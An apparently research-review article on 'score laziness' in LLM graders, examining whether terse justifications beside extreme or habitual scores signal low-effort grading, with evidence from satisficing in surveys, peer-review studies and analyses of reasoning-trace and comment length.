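# Score laziness in LLM graders: what short justifications say about the scores they accompany

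## What a grader writes and what score laziness would mean

A grader is a large language model that scores a piece of text or compares it with another. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM judge". Developers use graders to mark essays, rank chatbots on benchmarks and supply rewards when training new models, largely because human markers are slow and expensive. Most graders return a short written explanation with the score.

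Score laziness means that a grader gives a score without making the assessment the task calls for, although it could have done so. The term reflects a suspicion that such scores can be recognised by a very short explanation accompanying either a score at the end of the scale or the score the grader gives to nearly everything.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a biology teacher asks why leaves look green. The rubric gives 5 for naming chlorophyll and explaining that it absorbs red and blue light and reflects green, 3 for naming chlorophyll but getting the light wrong, and 1 for nothing relevant. A student writes that leaves are green because chlorophyll soaks up green light from the sun. The grader receives the question, the rubric and the answer in one prompt and returns "Score: 3. Names chlorophyll, but claims it absorbs green light, when it reflects it." It could also have returned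 "Score: 3. Partly correct." Both scores are correct, but the grader could have written the longer explanation only by reading this answer or one very like it, while the shorter one would fit many other answers.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, lists three outputs a grader can produce: the result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the text. The justification is the explanation that the reader sees beside the score. Its length depends heavily on the prompt. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which asks for detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, followed by a whole number from 0 to 4.

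Scoring one item alone, as in the biology example, is pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the model sees two answers and picks the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for both, with a rating from 1 to 10 for pointwise grading and a choice between response A and response B for pairwise. Score laziness is mainly a question about pointwise grading, because a choice between two answers has no scale. The nearest pairwise equivalent to a habitual score is a habit of picking the answer in a certain position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this habit in 21 graders. It ranged from almost none to a departure of 19 percentage points from an even split, in the small model Qwen 3 8B.

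Prompts also differ in whether they ask for the score or the explanation first. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The score can therefore depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. If the score comes first, the model writes the explanation with the score already fixed.

A grader's score can change substantially depending on whether it writes its reasons before or after the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). An early version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. A later version of GPT-4 showed hardly any difference. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human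 ones, so the experiment doesn't show which order is more accurate.

One might expect explanation first to win, on the view that the model then thinks before it marks. Several later results go the other way:

- In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a model trained to score essays was consistently more accurate when it gave the score before the rationale.
- *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports closer agreement with human annotators for score first. Because the researchers needed only the score, this also cut the cost of a judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.
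- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared explanation first, verdict first and verdict alone on medical and scientific answers. Verdict first was the most accurate in five of eight settings. The reference there was a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accurate" means agreement with those models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then give a wrong verdict based on it. When a grader gives the score first, it writes the justification afterward, so the justification's length cannot have affected the score.

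### Justifications and reasoning traces

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text the model generates for itself before it answers. The trace is easy to confuse with the justification, because both read like an account of how the model reached the score. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by purpose in *State over Tokens*. The final answer is for the reader, and the trace helps produce that answer. They compare the model to a person whose memory goes blank every ten seconds and who solves a problem by adding one word to a whiteboard each time. The person uses the board to continue the work, but it need not record every calculation, and an onlooker may misread it.

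A grader can therefore reason at length, print a score and add four words of justification, and the reader may see only those four words. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, says that customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the company's API.

Conversely, a model can write a justification without having graded anything. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), researchers gave a model an item and the score a human had already assigned, and had it write explanations of how one could arrive at that score. The explanations might be sensible even though the model had not chosen the score.

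Studies of length usually measure either reasoning traces or justifications. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, counted the tokens in reasoning traces, while *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) counted the words and sentences in ChatGPT's explanations. The correlations between length and score mostly have opposite signs in the two studies. The studies also used different tasks and models, so their results do not contradict each other, but a finding about traces cannot be assumed to hold for justifications. Some studies include neither. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, switched off reasoning in six models and had them return a single number.

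### Extreme scores and default scores

An extreme score is the lowest or highest value on the scale. A default score is the value a grader gives most often regardless of the item, and it can fall anywhere on the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that model scores clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores clustered near the top, which produced many ties.

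The default score can also be at either end of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 of its own answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave 78.9% of them a 5. This percentage is the modal share, the fraction of items that receive the most common score.

When a grader's default score is also the top of the scale, the scores cannot show whether short justifications go with the top score or with the default. A grader whose default is 3 can separate the two explanations, because its short justifications would cluster either in the middle of the scale or at the ends.

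A high modal share is also weak evidence of a default in the full sense, where the grader would give the same score whatever the item. If four-fifths of the answers in a batch are excellent, a careful grader will give four-fifths of them a 5.

### The argument and where it can fail

The case for reading a terse, common score as a lazy one has four premises:

1. Short justifications go with extreme or default scores.
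2. A short justification shows that the grader did little assessment.
3. Scores given with little assessment are less accurate.
4. The grader could have done better.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has reason to distrust a bare "5, excellent", or a bare "3, partly correct" from a grader that gives everyone a 3. But each premise has at least one case where the sign is present and nothing has gone wrong.

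Justification length can vary with the score for reasons other than laziness. A student who hands in an empty page deserves a 1, and "The answer is blank" is a complete justification. A perfect answer to the biology question needs little more, because the grader only has to confirm that the required points are there, whereas for a middling answer it has to explain what is missing. Short justifications would then cluster at the ends of the scale because those scores take less explaining. A short justification can also be appropriate at the midpoint. In *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), a grader rated how far a participant in a discussion leaned towards deficiency or excess in a given value, and had to give a concise reason each time. A score of 3 covered balanced, mixed or insufficient evidence, so a 3 with a one-line reason was the correct output when the participant had written nothing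 relevant.

Inferring from a short text that the grader did little assessment is even less reliable, because the person who writes the prompt often fixes the length. A short text then shows only that the grader followed instructions. The prompt in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) limits each explanation to one or two sentences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes one prompt that asks for a "short explanation" and another that forbids any explanation.

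Some graders write nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested classifier-like systems that read the rubric and the text and return only probabilities over the permitted answers. Across 27 comparisons with an ordinary language model grader, one of these systems, Jev, was significantly more accurate in four, significantly less accurate in four, and not significantly different in 19. These results show that a grader can be competent without writing an explanation, though they don't prove that a language model that writes little has assessed the text properly, because Jev is a different kind of system.

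A score given without reading the answer can be at least as accurate, by the usual measure, as one given after reading it. Rao and Callison-Burch included a baseline that ignored the text and always predicted the same score. On HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies with human ratings, it matched the human score exactly 60.0% of the time. The three language model graders, which did read the replies, managed 39.2%, 46.8% and 54.6%. Repeating one value produces many exact matches when human scores cluster on that value, but it can't tell a good reply from a bad one. A test of whether scores given without reading are worse therefore needs some measure of discrimination as well as the grading error (the distance between the grader's score and the reference score, usually a human expert's).

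The remaining claim is that the grader could have done better, which distinguishes laziness from inability. Kim and colleagues tested how well seventeen graders separated right from wrong answers to hard mathematics and science questions. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.934 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 0.696. If Llama gives a 5 to a flawed proof, it may well have missed the flaw after checking as thoroughly as it can, but its terse 5 would look the same as one from GPT-5.4.

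To show that a model is lazy, one has to change the conditions and see the same model improve. Ma and Liu (2025) ran a similar test on ordinary writing in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They use "laziness" for answers that stop early or skip parts of a request. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 326 words when the prompt called for 1,000. With an added instruction to be exhaustive it wrote 988, so it had been able to write more. (Ma and Liu also raised the randomness of the output in that condition, which slightly confounds the comparison.) When asked for a list of items, the model wrote 299 words with the plain prompt and 269 with the added instruction.

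A grader that writes more when prompted to may only be padding, as is easy to do in an essay, so the test is whether its scores also improve. "Laziness" here means a gap between what the model does and what it can do, and doesn't require the model to have a wish to avoid work. Survey researchers similarly use "satisficing" to describe a respondent settling for an acceptable answer to save effort.

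### The length of the graded text

Most published work on length and graders is about the tendency to prefer longer answers, often called verbosity bias. That work looks at the length of the text being graded, which in the biology example would be the student's paragraph. Score laziness concerns the grader's own remark about that paragraph.

Estimates of verbosity bias vary with the method. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the grader's choice, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their graders. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with padded versions nearly three times as long, so that the right verdict was a tie. He measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter answer.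 When the shorter answer was a truncated one, all five of his graders chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Some preference for length is therefore a preference for content. This fits *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which argues that length affects graders' choices through the amount of information in an answer.

Justifications may be longer for long essays, which give a grader more to comment on. If that grader also favours long essays, long justifications will go with high scores for reasons unrelated to effort. A study of justification length ought to hold the length of the graded text constant, or at least adjust for it.

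Researchers have mostly tested the four premises separately, using different models and tasks and often different kinds of text. Larionov and colleagues related the length of reasoning traces to both score and error. Their results help show whether more reasoning leads to more accurate scores, but are little evidence about the justification a reader sees. Kim and colleagues measured how scores cluster and how well graders discriminate, but did not examine explanations. Findings like these do not establish the full argument. Even if one grader writes its shortest remarks beside its 5s, and another grader loses accuracy on a different task when it reasons less, the first grader's 5s could all be deserved.

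## Low effort in human raters and how far the comparison holds

The suspicion that a common score with a terse justification is a lazy one has a precedent in survey research. The idea of satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer to save effort, goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's work on decisions in the 1950s. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later applied it to surveys, and many survey researchers still use his 1991 account.

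### Four steps and how people shorten them

*Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* (Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann, 2020) describes the four steps that the account assumes. Respondents work out what the question means, retrieve relevant information, combine it into a judgment and turn that judgment into one of the permitted answers. A grader marking the biology answer would have to understand the question and rubric, find what the student wrote about light, weigh it against the rubric and settle on a 3.

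In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do them carelessly. A tired teacher might spot the word "chlorophyll" and barely read the rest. In strong satisficing, people skip comprehension, retrieval and judgment and just give an answer that will seem acceptable. A teacher might give everyone a 3, for example. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the question is hard and when the respondent has little ability or motivation.

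The account predicts many behaviours. *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data* (Barge and Gehlbach, 2012) lists Krosnick's: taking the first reasonable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, endorsing the status quo, giving the same rating to a whole series of items, answering "don't know", and choosing at random. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2022) also includes tendencies to choose the neutral midpoint and to choose the ends of the scale. Schmidt and colleagues expected weak satisficing to produce shorter and quicker answers to open-ended questions, and strong satisficing to produce nonsense or a "don't know".

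The list includes both the middle and the ends of the scale, so the theory does not predict which score a low-effort grader would favour. Each behaviour can also have a cause other than low effort. Bais and colleagues point out that someone who picks the first option five times in a row may be taking a shortcut or answering truthfully. *Can response latencies be used to detect survey satisficing* raises the same doubt about the usual indicators in general.

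Some of the early evidence came from rating scales. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, analysed the answers of about 470 Americans who had rated the importance of thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education gave ratings that varied less and were nearer the top of the scale, though the correlation between education and variation was a modest 0.25. Parents, who presumably cared more about the topic, did not distinguish between the qualities any better than people without children, which fits poorly with what the theory says about motivation.

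Krosnick and Alwin then removed the people who had given nearly uniform ratings. In the full sample, valuing self-direction in a child had almost no relation to valuing conformity (a correlation of −0.12). As they removed more people, the correlation fell to as low as −0.47, closer to what researchers find when respondents have to rank the qualities. Krosnick and Alwin concluded that satisficing had hidden real differences in values. But some of the change follows from the selection itself, because anyone who rates everything alike, whether from haste or conviction, must rate self-direction and conformity alike.

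### Whether the signs go together

Survey respondents who show one sign of low effort often don't show the others, which suggests that low effort may not have a single cause. Barge and Gehlbach measured four behaviours in online surveys of 20,952 students in Lithuania and 755 at a selective American university: quitting early, skipping questions, rushing, and giving an identical rating to every item in a block. Most students did at least one of these (61% in Lithuania and 81% in the United States), but only about 1% and 10% did three or more. Identical ratings and rushing had a correlation of just 0.1 in both surveys. Some other pairs had negative correlations, partly because a student who has quit can't go on skipping questions. *Identifying Optimizers, Extremists, and Indifferents*, a study of a three-wave panel survey, likewise treats "extremists" and "indifferents" as separate groups.

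Students who satisficed heavily did give more implausible answers. Barge and Gehlbach combined the four measures into an index and compared the students who scored highest on it with those who showed none of the behaviours. In Lithuania, 76% of the high scorers reported a perfect grade average, against 2.4% of the others. They were also more likely to say that they never studied (6.5% against 1.5%). Yet their answers looked better on a standard check of data quality. The internal consistency of a set of questions on academic engagement rose from 0.841 to 0.896, largely because identical ratings always agree. A grader that gives nearly everything a 5 would look consistent for the same reason.

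The closest survey equivalent to a short justification is a short answer to an open-ended question. Schmidt and colleagues pooled 29 German web surveys from 2009 to 2015 that asked 32,494 people to name the country's most important political problem. The researchers recorded each answer's length in characters, the time it took and whether coders could interpret it as naming a problem. About 88% of answers were interpretable by this standard, under which "unemployment" counted but "don't know" and "asdf" did not.

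For some groups the three measures agreed. People with a strong interest in politics wrote more, took longer and gave more interpretable answers, and so did the highly educated. For others, length was misleading:

- People who identified strongly with a party wrote answers about 8% shorter than people with no party, but their answers were 6 percentage points more likely to be interpretable.
- When the question came late in the survey, people answered faster and were about 8 points less likely to give an interpretable answer. The length of their answers did not change detectably.
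- Smartphone users wrote about 15% less than people at a computer, with no detectable difference in interpretability.

Anyone judging effort by length alone would have distrusted the party supporters and the smartphone users, and would have missed the decline late in the survey. Schmidt and colleagues therefore warn against relying on length or speed alone. But someone who wrote down the first problem that came to mind would pass their own measure, so it detects strong satisficing better than weak satisficing. From the eighteenth survey on, the form also limited answers to 100 characters, much as a grading prompt may ask for one sentence.

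Survey answers and justifications also serve different purposes. "Unemployment" fully answers the question about Germany, but a marker's comment has to explain a score, and some scores need more explanation than others.

Bais and colleagues examined whether low effort is a stable trait of certain people, using ten Dutch surveys that drew on the same panel of respondents. They compared age groups and levels of education on eight behaviours, including neutral, extreme and identical answers. No group showed any of these behaviours consistently across all or almost all of the surveys. Many groups showed more of a behaviour than other people in some surveys and less in others. They conclude that the behaviour may depend substantially on the survey and its questions.

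This result is about groups, and individuals could still have stable habits. *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2020), an earlier study of individuals, found signs of consistency mainly in fast responding, slow responding and refusals to tell. If LLM graders are similar, a default score on one rubric may disappear on another, so testing a single rubric isn't enough to attribute it to the model.

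### Lazy thinking in peer review

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to grading than answering a survey is, because reviewers judge a text and have to give reasons. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, collected criticisms from reviews of research on language technology. They define lazy thinking as dismissing or criticising a paper based on superficial rules of thumb or preconceptions instead of thorough analysis. Reviewers who do this raise concerns without substantial supporting evidence. One reviewer, for example, called an approach useful "but not very novel" and cited no earlier work that had done the same thing.

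Under this definition, a criticism is lazy if it lacks support, whatever its length. Most passages in the dataset are one sentence long, but a sound criticism can also be that short. "Names chlorophyll, but claims it absorbs green light" points to something in the answer that anyone can check. A page of general complaints about novelty with no references would still be lazy.

To build the dataset, Purkayastha and colleagues had GPT-4 extract 1,776 candidate passages from the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 of them, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. The labels cover sixteen types of lazy thinking, such as asking for extra experiments without saying why. Other labels mark passages that were not lazy or that gave too little information to tell.

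The students first practised on small batches while the team improved the guidelines. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 with the existing conference guidelines, 0.38 with fuller descriptions of each type and 0.52 once the guidelines included examples. The last figure comes from a new batch of passages, so the guidelines may not account for all of the improvement. A fresh group of annotators reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. In the first round, the students mostly agreed on which passages were unproblematic but disagreed about which type of laziness the others showed.

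The task was hard for models that had not been trained on the dataset. On the first batch of 50 passages, seven open models correctly judged whether a passage was lazy between 44% and 69% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%. They named the correct type in 12% to 35% of cases. After training on the dataset, the best results rose to 75% for detection and 46% for type on that batch, and were 91% and 59% on the third. All seven models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

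The annotators read the reviews but not the papers, so they could see that a criticism lacked support but not how carefully the reviewer had read the paper. A reviewer may spend a day on a manuscript, correctly conclude that the idea is old and write only "not novel". The label therefore identifies an inadequate explanation, but the assessment behind it may have been sound.

Purkayastha and colleagues also had doctoral students rewrite 50 reviews, both with the lazy passages flagged and with only the general guidelines. Evaluators found the rewrites made with flags more constructive than the originals in 85% of comparisons, and preferred them to the guidelines-only rewrites in 70%. Better explanations were therefore possible, but the experiment does not show that the original reviewers could have produced them, because other people did the rewriting.

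### Applying satisficing to models

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied the survey theory directly to language models. He had three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 label 816 biomedical papers, which experts had already labelled, by whether their main contribution was an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. He matched three problems in surveys to problems in models and borrowed a check for each.

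| Problem in surveys | Parallel in models | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People favour options at the start or end of a list | The model favours a position or a label such as "A" | Change which option comes first |
| People contradict themselves when a question reverses its meaning | The model gives contradictory answers to a question and its negation | Ask which types are *not* the main contribution |
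| Small changes in wording or context shift people's answers | Small changes to the prompt shift the model's answers | Move parts of the prompt around |

An answer that changes under such a check probably did not depend on the paper alone. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, depending on the check. The largest, with 405 billion, changed somewhat more than 5% on average. Labels changed most often for interesting hypotheses, the rarest category, where the labels that changed were in some cases more accurate than those that stayed the same.

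Li also proposes a reliability score based on the model's probabilities. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each label, such as whether the paper's main contribution is a technical advance. Li takes the probability of "yes" for each label and rescales these so that they add up to 1. He then measures how far the result is from an even spread:

R = Σ pᵢ ln(k × pᵢ)

pᵢ is the rescaled probability of label i, and k is the number of labels. With three labels, R runs from 0, when all three are equally probable, to about 1.10, when one label has all the probability. For an article on health care priorities in Oregon, the smallest model's probabilities were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, which gives an R of 0.00. Li treats labels with an R up to 0.36 as unreliable. By that standard, 45.8% of the smallest model's labels were unreliable, compared with 9.7% of the middle model's and 5.0% of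 the largest model's.

R measures how strongly a model prefers one answer, not how carefully it reached that answer. A grader that was almost certain every essay deserved a 5 would get nearly the highest possible R, even if it ignored the essays. A low R can also be appropriate. The largest model scored only 0.13 on a paper about simulating predators and prey, where its preference was divided between the labels for a new finding and a technical advance. It chose the expert's label, and Li notes that the boundary between the two can be subtle in modelling papers. R can therefore identify guesses, but it would miss a grader that confidently gives the same score by default.

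Li's results don't separate laziness from inability either. The small model may have changed its labels because it could not understand the abstracts well enough. Li also limited every model to a single token of output and told it to reply with only its choice, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have done better if they had written out an assessment first.

### Graders without boredom

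One objection to the comparison is that a model does not get tired or bored, while much of the survey evidence is about fatigue and boredom. In Barge and Gehlbach's Lithuanian survey, about 1% of students gave identical ratings throughout the first block of questions and 2.5% throughout the last. A grader that receives each essay in a separate prompt starts from the same state every time, so fatigue should not build up over a thousand essays. It also gains no free time by finishing early.

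This removes motivation, at least in its ordinary sense, from Krosnick's three causes. Difficulty and ability still apply, since some essays are harder to mark and some models are worse at marking. Other things can also cut an assessment short. Li's one-token limit left no room for written reasoning, however hard the paper was. A prompt that asks for the score first makes the model choose a number before it writes any reasons. Training that rewards brief answers can have a similar effect. GPT-4o wrote far less than requested until Ma and Liu told it to be exhaustive, so a model can write much less than it is able to for reasons other than boredom.

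"Satisficing" usefully describes a grader's assessment that stops too early, but it should not be taken to mean that the grader stops for the same reason a person does. If fatigue were the cause, scores would become more uniform over a long run of separately prompted essays. If the prompt or the output limit is the cause, scores should be equally uniform from the first essay and change when the instructions change. This is easier to test in a model than in a person, because a researcher can give the model the same essay again under new instructions, and it will have no memory of the first attempt.

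## How the length of the explanation varies with the score

The first premise in the case against terse scores is that short justifications go with extreme or default scores. Researchers can check this with only the scores and a word count, without knowing which scores are right. But those who have measured length mostly report a single correlation (r) between length and score. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Here, a negative r means longer texts go with lower scores.

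Two studies give the fullest figures. Larionov and colleagues measured the length of reasoning traces, and Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, measured the length of the comments a reader would see. Both studies used older models, such as o3-mini and GPT-4o, so current graders may behave differently.

### Reasoning traces

Larionov and colleagues had reasoning models grade machine translations in three language pairs and sixteen systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Humans had already rated all these texts. The researchers correlated the number of tokens in each reasoning trace with both the grader's score and its grading error.

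OpenAI's o3-mini lets the user set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. DeepSeek-R1 is a large Chinese model. R1 Llama 70B and R1 Qwen 32B are smaller models trained to imitate it. The table gives the correlations with trace length. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Grader | Score, translations | Score, summaries | Error, translations | Error, summaries |
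|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.474 | −0.209 | −0.118 | −0.156 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | −0.414 | −0.189 | −0.110 | −0.090 |
| o3-mini, low effort | −0.346 | −0.149 | −0.091 | −0.006* |
| R1 Llama 70B | −0.208 | −0.221 | −0.042 | 0.026 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | −0.150 | −0.216 | −0.003* | −0.122 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.019 | −0.010 | −0.015 | −0.054 |

At every setting, o3-mini reasoned longer about the texts it scored lower. The link was strongest for translations at high effort, where a straight line accounts for about 22% of the variation (r²). For summaries at the same setting, it accounts for only about 4%.

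DeepSeek-R1 showed practically no link between length and score on either task. This doesn't match the strong negative correlation across all models that Larionov and colleagues describe in their conclusion. They write "almost all models" in their abstract, which is closer, but "strong" still fits only o3-mini on translations.

In the translation task, part of the link between score and length also comes from the prompt, which asks the grader to list the errors, label each one by type and severity, and score the translation on that basis. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method and gives the usual penalties of 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a failure to translate at all. Each further error therefore lowers the score and gives the model more to write about. In the excerpts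 that Larionov and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 goes through the translation phrase by phrase, quoting each error and deciding how serious it is.

The prompt for summaries sets out criteria but doesn't ask for a list of errors, and o3-mini's correlations on that task were less than half as large. These smaller correlations are probably a better guide to ordinary grading, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

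o3-mini's grading errors also tended to be slightly smaller when its traces were longer. At high effort the correlations were −0.118 for translations and −0.156 for summaries, so trace length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in error. These correlations compare different texts, so they can't show that longer reasoning would have made the score for a given text more accurate. A long trace can also end in a bad score, as when DeepSeek-R1 found two minor problems with wording and structure and then exaggerated their seriousness.

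Zhan and colleagues grouped reasoning traces by the score that human experts had given the translation. The median length was about the same across scores, which fits the near-zero correlations for DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models they analysed. But when the human score was very high or very low, the models used more tokens if they agreed with the experts than if they disagreed.

The extreme scores in this result are the experts', not the models', so it isn't evidence that short traces produce lazy extreme scores. If the experts find a translation perfect and the model disagrees, the model must have given it a lower score. The short, mistaken traces at the top of the experts' scale therefore led to scores that were not extreme enough. Zhan and colleagues also report that the models persistently found errors in translations that the experts considered error-free.

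### Comments on student writing

Wang and colleagues studied the marking of 141 literature reviews, written by 51 graduate students at Canadian universities who spoke English as a second language. The reviews averaged 1,321 words, including references. Human experts scored each review from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, ranging from the choice of sources to grammar and academic vocabulary, and could add a comment to each score. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B then did the same task.

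The prompt asked for the score before the comment. It also told the models to be as detailed and specific as possible and to start any comment with something positive. Comments were optional for the models as well, but the models always wrote one.

Wang and colleagues counted each comment's length in tokens, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks. They also used a version of GPT-4o to extract the faults each comment named, from citation errors to gaps in logic, and two people checked a sample of the results. They then calculated rank correlations, which show whether one quantity tends to fall as another rises, even if not in a straight line.

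The table covers the three human assessors with the most data. It also covers the models under two conditions, with all nine criteria in one prompt and with a separate prompt for each criterion.

| Grader | Average length | Faults per comment | Score and length | Score and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 104 | 3.8 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Human C | 62 | 1.3 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Human F | 47 | 1.3 | −0.37 | −0.47 |
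| GPT-4o, all at once | 65 | 2.1 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5, all at once | 97 | 2.4 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3, all at once | 68 | 2.2 | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o, separately | 381 | 6.1 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5, separately | 571 | 8.2 | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3, separately | 399 | 6.4 | −0.04 | −0.23 |

When GPT-4o marked all the criteria at once, the length of its comments correlated only weakly with the score (−0.11), but the number of faults they named correlated with it about as strongly (−0.48) as it did for human assessors C and F. GPT-4o's comments varied little in length, averaging 65 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, while C's averaged 62 with a standard deviation of 85. A comment that names one fault can be as long as one that names three if it includes more praise or explanation.

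Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on length than the score did. With a separate prompt for each criterion, GPT-4o's comments grew from 65 to 381 tokens, while its average score across the nine criteria moved only from about 6.2 to 6.4. GPT-4o named about three times as many faults and wrote about twice as many words on each. A rule that treated any comment under 100 tokens as lazy would reject nearly all the comments written without separate prompts and accept nearly all those written with them, even though the scores were similar.

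GPT-4o agreed somewhat better with the human assessors when it marked the criteria separately. Its scores were within one point of assessor F's 81% of the time, up from 68%. The longer comments can't have caused this, because GPT-4o gave each score before writing the comment when each criterion had its own prompt. Considering one criterion at a time may have helped, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

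The human assessors could also give a score without a comment. Assessor B commented on only 24% of scores, and this depended mainly on the criterion. B explained 91.5% of the grammar scores, which averaged 7.2, but only 5.6% of the scores for choice of sources, which averaged 6.7. Of these two criteria, B commented more often on the one with higher scores, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a missing comment were a sign of an easy high score. The correlations in the table leave out scores without comments, so they exclude most of B's marking.

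Some of the human comments were very short and fitted more than one score. Assessor F wrote "Decent number of citations" on three reviews and gave them a 6, a 7 and an 8. Assessor C wrote "Appropriate use of connectors" beside both a 7 and an 8. These comments resemble the bare "partly correct" in the biology example, but none of the scores is at either end of the scale.

The study includes few very high or very low scores. The models' average scores on the nine criteria ranged from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the standard deviations were mostly below 1. Every comment from the models named at least one fault, probably in part because the prompt asked what the student could improve, so none was a bare "10, excellent". By comparison, 56% of C's comments and 63% of F's named at least one fault. The negative correlations between score and length therefore apply to middling and good scores, and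 provide almost no evidence about very low ones.

### Why good work may need fewer words

Wang and colleagues argue that their result arises because a low score reflects many faults, and the assessor needs words to name them and justify the score. Larionov and colleagues similarly suggest that models reason for longer when they find more errors. This explanation, the content account, attributes length to how much there is to say and requires no difference in effort.

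Suppose a grader starts at 10 and takes off a point for each fault. It writes 20 words of general remarks and 15 words on each fault. An essay with no faults gets a score of 10 and a 20-word justification, one with two faults gets an 8 and 50 words, and one with five gets a 5 and 95 words. The highest scores have the shortest justifications, even though the grader read every essay with equal care.

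If the account is right, the number of faults should follow the score more closely than length does, since length also depends on how wordy the grader is. Wang and colleagues found this for every model in every condition and for two of the three human assessors. The exception was assessor B, who left most scores without a comment.

This only partly supports the account. The models gave the score before writing the comment, so they may have chosen the number of faults to match it. A grader that gave a 5 without reading closely could then list several plausible weaknesses, which would produce the same correlation.

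The number of faults a comment names is also a poor measure of how closely it deals with the essay, because a grader could write a fault such as "Some sentences are unclear" about almost any essay. Wang and colleagues had another model, o1-mini, rate how specific the comments on two of the criteria were. When the graders had marked all the criteria at once, these ratings did not correlate with the number of faults named (−0.02), but they clearly correlated with the number of faults tied to a particular part of the essay (0.63).

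A text can also be hard to judge without having any faults to list. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models rated how likely various conclusions were. Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning traces for items on which people's ratings varied more (rank correlation 0.50). The equivalent in grading would be an answer that could reasonably get a 2 or a 4. If such answers often get a 3, reasoning traces will be longest in the middle of the scale, because the cases at the ends are clearer.

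Trace length was a weaker predictor of how long people took to judge the same items, with a correlation of at most 0.25 for any model. A long trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people would be slow to judge the item.

### Very low scores

Under the content account, the length of the justification for a very low score depends on what is wrong with the work. A translation can lose 25 points for 25 minor errors or for one passage left entirely untranslated. The grader needs 25 entries to explain the first loss and perhaps two words to explain the second. Justifications at the bottom of the scale should therefore be the longest when low scores come from many small faults, but short when they come from something missing.

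An answer with nothing relevant in it scores 1 on the biology rubric, so justifications should get longer from 1 to 3 and shorter again from 3 to 5.

Length also depends on the comment's purpose. A grader that is also meant to teach may write a long comment beside a 0. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined model-written feedback on statistics exams. Students with no points received explanations of the underlying concepts much more often than students with full marks, who mostly received more praise instead. Explaining what a confidence interval is, for example, can take a paragraph even if the student left the page blank.

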